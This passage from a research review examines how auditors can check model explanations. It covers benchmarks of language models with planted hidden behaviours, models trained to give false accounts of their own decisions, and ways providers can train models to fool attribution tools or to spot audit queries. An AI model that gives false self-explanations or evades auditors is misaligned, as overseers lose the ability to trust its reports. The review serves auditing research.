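The ranking of tools has also changed since February. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned, a method that beat every earlier tool on the benchmark. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) improved on honesty steering. On the models trained on documents, its version found 83% to 91% of the behaviours, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. So white-box tools had performed poorly at least partly because of how people built them.

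The benchmark may also favour black-box tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model puts its planted bias into words and how often a black-box audit finds it. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour has practised writing about that behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on implanted behaviours can depend heavily on the training method, and it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

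### When the model's own explanation is missing or false

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for what a model can put into words. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as the price and colour of a car. Each copy followed its own hidden rule based on one to four of the fields. A third of the copies learned to give their true reasons, a third learned to cite fields the rule didn't use, and a third got no training in explanation.

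In a test similar to the credit audit, an agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy in per cent.

| Extra information | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
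| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself is the best method if it answers truthfully. Otherwise, attributions help but the newer tools don't. Relevance patching is an attribution method related to layer-wise relevance propagation. The plain gradient's lead of about three points is not much larger than the margin of error on each figure, but it appeared in all three groups.

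Accuracy understates what the attributions revealed, because the agent also needed the exact thresholds in the rule to be accurate. In the group with no explanations, the agent's score for naming the right fields was 78.4 out of 100 with relevance patching and 61.6 without extra information. This score would matter more than accuracy to an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden field.

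Zhong and colleagues then examined what determined each tool's scores for five of the fields. Whether a field was part of the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation for relevance patching and 19% for gradients, but at most 2% for the other tools they analysed. With the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, almost half the variation depended on which field was being scored. Such a tool shows that the model has processed "colour", whether or not colour affects the decision.

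This is good evidence that attributions have discriminative sensitivity in language models, at least for simple rules over labelled fields. It isn't evidence that they resist manipulation, because the model was trained to give false verbal explanations, and no one trained it to produce misleading gradients.

### Comparing a decision with the model's account of it

An auditor could also use attributions to check whether a model's account of itself comes from the process that makes its decisions. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to choose products for fictional characters. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. In a separate conversation, the model had to report the weights it used, which it had never been trained to do.

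The model learned to follow the hidden weights in its choices before it learned to report accurately. Early in training, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues call the later model faithful, meaning that its reports match its behaviour.

They then trained 32 pairs of adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character, but one was added to the early model and the other to the late model. The researchers used integrated gradients to score how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and, separately, to the reports. They measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if both tasks rely on the same parts in the same proportions.

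The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the unfaithful models, the contributions to the reports also peaked at layer 38, but the contributions to the choices peaked at layer 49.

The researchers checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect, so the two tasks do share more of their parts in those models.

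It is less certain that the similarity score detects faithfulness, because every faithful model in the comparison was built on the late model and every unfaithful one on the early model. The score could therefore reflect some other effect of longer training. A separate experiment makes the researchers' explanation more plausible. They trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, which forced it to store the preferences in those layers, and its reports were markedly more accurate than when they trained later layers too.

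The score also isn't enough to tell whether an individual model is faithful. The faithful models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so if they follow a bell curve, about one in six faithful models scores below the unfaithful models' average. Atkinson and colleagues accept that a low score is weak evidence against a model, but they treat a high score as sufficient evidence that its reports are faithful. That may be true of models that weren't trained to raise the score. But a provider could add a term to the training loss that rewards similar attributions for both tasks, much as Heo and colleagues did to produce false heatmaps. The experiment didn't include a model trained that way.

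## What an auditor with limited access can verify

Atkinson and colleagues needed the model's weights to compare its choices with its reports. Most outside auditors never get the weights. A lender may hand over only a spreadsheet of decisions and charts, which limits the kinds of manipulation the auditor can catch.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can check | What can still go wrong |
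|---|---|---|
| Decisions with the provider's explanations | Whether the explanations contradict the decisions in the supplied files | The provider may have picked the files, the explanation method and its settings |
| Free queries | Whether changing a field changes the output; LIME or SHAP with the auditor's own settings and comparison group | The answers may come from another model, or from a rule reserved for artificial records |
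| Weights | Gradients, worst-case attacks, internal circuits, and any detector added around the model | Training may have shaped the maps, and the deployed weights may be different |
| Training data and code | Fooling terms in the loss, tags or triggers in the data, comparison with retrained models | The provider may hand over a cleaned-up version |

Some manipulations can mislead even an auditor who has access to the weights. Computing GradCAM correctly on one of Heo and colleagues' fine-tuned networks still produces the false map. The deception was exposed by perturbing the pixels and measuring how the score changes, which requires only queries.

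More access also doesn't show that the audited model is the one that makes the decisions. To check that, the auditor has to get past decisions from an independent source, such as the applicants, and see whether the model reproduces them.

### Checking explanations against decisions

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who receives the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people and can't submit other inputs. Rejected applicants who pool their letters are in this position.

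They describe a local explanation of a yes-or-no classifier $f$ at an input $x$ as a pair $(R_x,g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region around $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple classifier meant to imitate $f$ inside it. For example, a lender might explain a rejection with "we reject everyone who earns 30,000 to 35,000 and owes more than 40% of that". Here $R_x$ is a box, and $g_x$ always outputs "reject". Gradients and LIME fit this scheme less directly, as linear classifiers on a small neighbourhood, and SHAP doesn't fit it.

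Let $\mu$ be the distribution of applicants. Three quantities matter:

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\,\big|\,x'\in R_x\big],\qquad L_\gamma=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[L(x)\ge\gamma\big],\qquad \lambda=\inf_x\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big[x'\in R_x\big]$$

The local loss $L(x)$ is the share of applicants in the region for whom the explanation is wrong. If the explanation predicts denial for all 200 people in the region and the lender approved 10 of them, the local loss is 5%. The explainability loss $L_\gamma$ is the share of all explanations whose local loss reaches a threshold $\gamma$ chosen by the auditor. The locality $\lambda$ is the share of applicants in the smallest region, so a low value means very narrow explanations.

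The auditor wants to estimate $L_\gamma$ to within $\epsilon_2$, with some slack $\epsilon_1$ on the threshold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, it needs at most

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

people. They also prove a lower bound. Write $\epsilon$ for the larger of the two tolerances. For any auditing method, some classifier and explainer with locality $\lambda$ make it fail at least a third of the time if the sample has at most

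$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

people, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, both bounds grow roughly as $1/\lambda$.

Suppose applicants have 20 independent features, and each explanation covers a box defined by one range per feature, with half of all applicants falling within each range. The box then contains about one in a million applicants ($2^{-20}$). If the auditor collects 100,000 decisions with explanations, about 91% of the boxes will contain no one in the sample except the applicant whose decision is being explained, so the auditor has no evidence about those explanations.

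The auditor can learn a little more than that figure suggests. Across all 100,000 boxes, the auditor would see about 9,500 cases of one applicant falling into another's box. That is enough to estimate how often the explanations fail on average, and to expose a lender who makes them up at random. It isn't enough to estimate $L_\gamma$ reliably, because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average failure rate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose $L_\gamma$ to distinguish those two cases, so part of the difficulty comes from measuring more than the average.

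A regulator could require each explanation to cover a larger region, but an accurate explanation may only hold in a small one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place data on three concentric spheres, with one label on the middle sphere and the other label on the inner and outer ones. A large ball around a point on the outer sphere includes parts of spheres with different labels, which no flat boundary can separate well. A ball small enough to avoid this contains hardly any data. They prove that any linear explanation at such a point has a local loss of at least $1/6$ or covers at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features.

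With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion. If every region were that small, 100,000 explanations would produce about nine cases in which one person falls into another's region. They expect explanations of photographs to be far more local, but they argue this from examples, not measurements.

An auditor who can query the model freely avoids this obstacle by creating records inside any region. About 185 records would be enough to estimate a local loss to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, however rare applicants in that region are. But the records have to resemble real applicants, because a model can treat unrealistic ones differently.

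Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing their check is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider. For example, the bank that added a multiple of "0.4 times income minus taxes" to its score would pass. Its altered model is linear, so the bank can offer the model itself as $g_x$ and the whole population as $R_x$, which gives an explainability loss of zero and a locality of 1. The huge weights on income and taxes still hide the effect of gender. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access, such as the model's parameters or the training data.

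### Explanations that save queries

An honest explanation can be very useful to an auditor who can query the model freely. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider whether a model uses a particular feature, which they take to mean that changing only that feature sometimes changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of records that differ only in that feature. If the decision changes for 1% of such pairs, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

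For a linear classifier, one truthful counterfactual explanation is enough to show whether the model uses a feature. The counterfactual here is the closest record that would have received the other decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom $2\times\text{income}+\text{neighbourhood}$ is at least 10, in suitable units, and an applicant has income 2 and neighbourhood score 1. The closest approved record has income 4 and neighbourhood score 2. The neighbourhood score changed, so the model uses it. If the model ignored neighbourhood, the closest approved record would still have a neighbourhood score of 1.

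Other kinds of explanation help less reliably. In the worst case, an anchor, which is a box of inputs where the decision stays the same, gives the auditor no information beyond the decision itself. Typical anchors cut the number of queries auditors needed by more than half on an income dataset. For decision trees, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the decision. On credit-default data, auditors needed an average of 54 queries with these paths to discover that a tree of depth 15 used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 with random testing.

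In all these tree experiments, the model used the feature in question. Clearing an honest lender would take longer, because the auditor would have to explore the whole tree to rule the feature out.

The savings depend on the provider telling the truth. The lender in the linear example could falsely return $(4.5,1)$ as the closest approved record instead of $(4,2)$, making the neighbourhood score appear irrelevant. Submitting $(4.5,1)$ as a query wouldn't expose the lie, because the model does approve that record. To find a closer one, the auditor could sample points inside the circle that is centred on the applicant and passes through $(4.5,1)$, as Yadav and colleagues suggest. The model approves only about 2% of those points, so this takes around 50 queries on average instead of one, and the share gets smaller with more features.

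Checking an anchor can take more work than auditing without it. Under the standard bound, an auditor needs about 18,400 samples to verify an anchor's claimed accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Using the 300 random pairs takes much less work, so Yadav and colleagues advise auditors who expect lies to ignore the anchors. They add that if the provider answers every query from a different model, the auditor can't detect this from the answers, and a trusted third party may have to hold the model.

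### When provider and recipient want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, would tell auditors to ignore all of the provider's explanations. They accept that explanations help people who share a goal, such as a team debugging its own model. But they consider post-hoc explanations pointless or even harmful when interests conflict, as when a bank has rejected someone and wants an explanation that the person can't contest.

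Their argument doesn't require a deliberate attack, because the bank can get different explanations through ordinary choices. For one person and one income model, two versions of SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method gave clearly different charts. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. In a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but the explanations for some of those shared predictions differed. In a toy example, changing SHAP's comparison group from one population to everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. An outsider would struggle to show that any of these choices was improper.

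They then argue that an examiner who can't query the model can't tell whether an explanation has anything to do with it. An examiner who can query it should test the decisions directly, for example by measuring approval rates for men and women on independent data, which makes the bank's explanation redundant. With the source code and training data, the examiner can run stronger tests but still can't single out one explanation as correct. If a network performs well, the examiner also has little basis for objecting that a different architecture would have produced an explanation less favorable to the bank.

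This argument is convincing against relying on explanations that the provider selects, but weaker against attributions in general. An auditor can still ask a precise question, such as how far each feature moved the score from a stated baseline, even if, as Bordt and colleagues say, a black-box model has no unique true reason for a decision. If a regulator fixes the method, the settings and the comparison group in advance, the provider can choose only the model.

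The "redundant" half of the dilemma also leaves out the number of queries an audit needs. Without explanations, Yadav and colleagues' tree audits would have reached the same answer but needed many more queries. A rejected applicant usually can't query the model, so the bank's letter may be all the evidence they have.

Bordt and colleagues allow the examiner to run tests that resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs them. With free queries, the auditor can run LIME or SHAP independently, although a model that recognises artificial records can still fool both. Access to the weights would reveal a detector added to recognise those records, and would let the auditor compute gradients and search for the most damaging inputs. But a large model is hard to interpret even with its weights. In the AuditBench experiments, tools that read a model's internals often did no better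 than talking to the model.

Bordt and colleagues recommend banning black boxes in favour of models simple enough to read directly where society is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion. They expect such models to resist manipulation better, but knew of no research that had tested this between parties with conflicting interests.

### Proving that an explanation follows the declared method

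*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check an explanation while the provider keeps the model's weights secret. The system uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. This works like a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the weights from it and the provider can't change them later. The architecture of the model is public.
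2. A customer submits a file and a random number. The provider adds a random number of its own, to which it committed earlier, and the sum determines the altered records that LIME uses. Neither side can choose convenient ones.
3. The provider returns the prediction, the LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed weights.
4. The customer's software checks the proof.

Repeating LIME's linear fit inside a proof would be slow, so the provider instead supplies the fitted model and a lower bound on the loss that any fit could achieve. If the fitted model's loss is within $\epsilon$ of that bound, it is also within $\epsilon$ of the best possible loss.

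On three standard tabular datasets, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A variant that first looks for a nearby record with the opposite decision, so that LIME has both outcomes to compare, took almost five minutes. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Rounding the networks' weights for the proof system reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. These figures show that the method is practical for a small credit model, but they can't be used to estimate how much time or computation a large language model would require.

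The proof stops a provider from computing the charts on a fairer model, switching models after the audit, or rerunning LIME until it produces a harmless chart. Queries alone can't rule these out. An applicant can also check that the proved prediction matches the decision they received.

But the proof shows only that the explanation is LIME's output for the committed model. Suppose a provider trains a network to behave like Slack and colleagues' model, which hid its use of race from LIME, and commits to it. Every proof will be valid, yet every chart will show a harmless feature instead of race. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say that preventing such deception requires a zero-knowledge proof of training.

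Such a proof would show that the committed weights came from a stated training procedure and a committed dataset. Someone would still have to inspect both, because the proof would be just as valid if the stated loss contained a fooling term. Even without that term, a provider might get a similar result by adding artificial records with harmless labels to the data.

### What the law and the companies' pledges require

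Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit, to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Bordt and colleagues complained in 2022 that the draft left the technical meaning of this requirement open, and the final text kept nearly the same wording. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions made using high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

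Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 of the EU AI Act names an explanation method, sets a test of accuracy or gives an expert acting for the affected person access to the model. Article 74 gives public authorities access to training data and, under conditions, source code. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 13 and 86, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so lenders may have to comply later.

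The US rule on adverse action notices doesn't prescribe a test of accuracy either. The newest audit commitments concern AI developers instead of lenders. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord named no auditors and wasn't legally binding.

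According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of 4 December 2026 in The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed that each will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They also promised minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

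The AI companies' reported commitments to hire auditors don't specify what access the auditors will get or mention testing explanations. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Unless the companies agree to more, each company's contract will determine whether an auditor sees a model's weights or only its answers.
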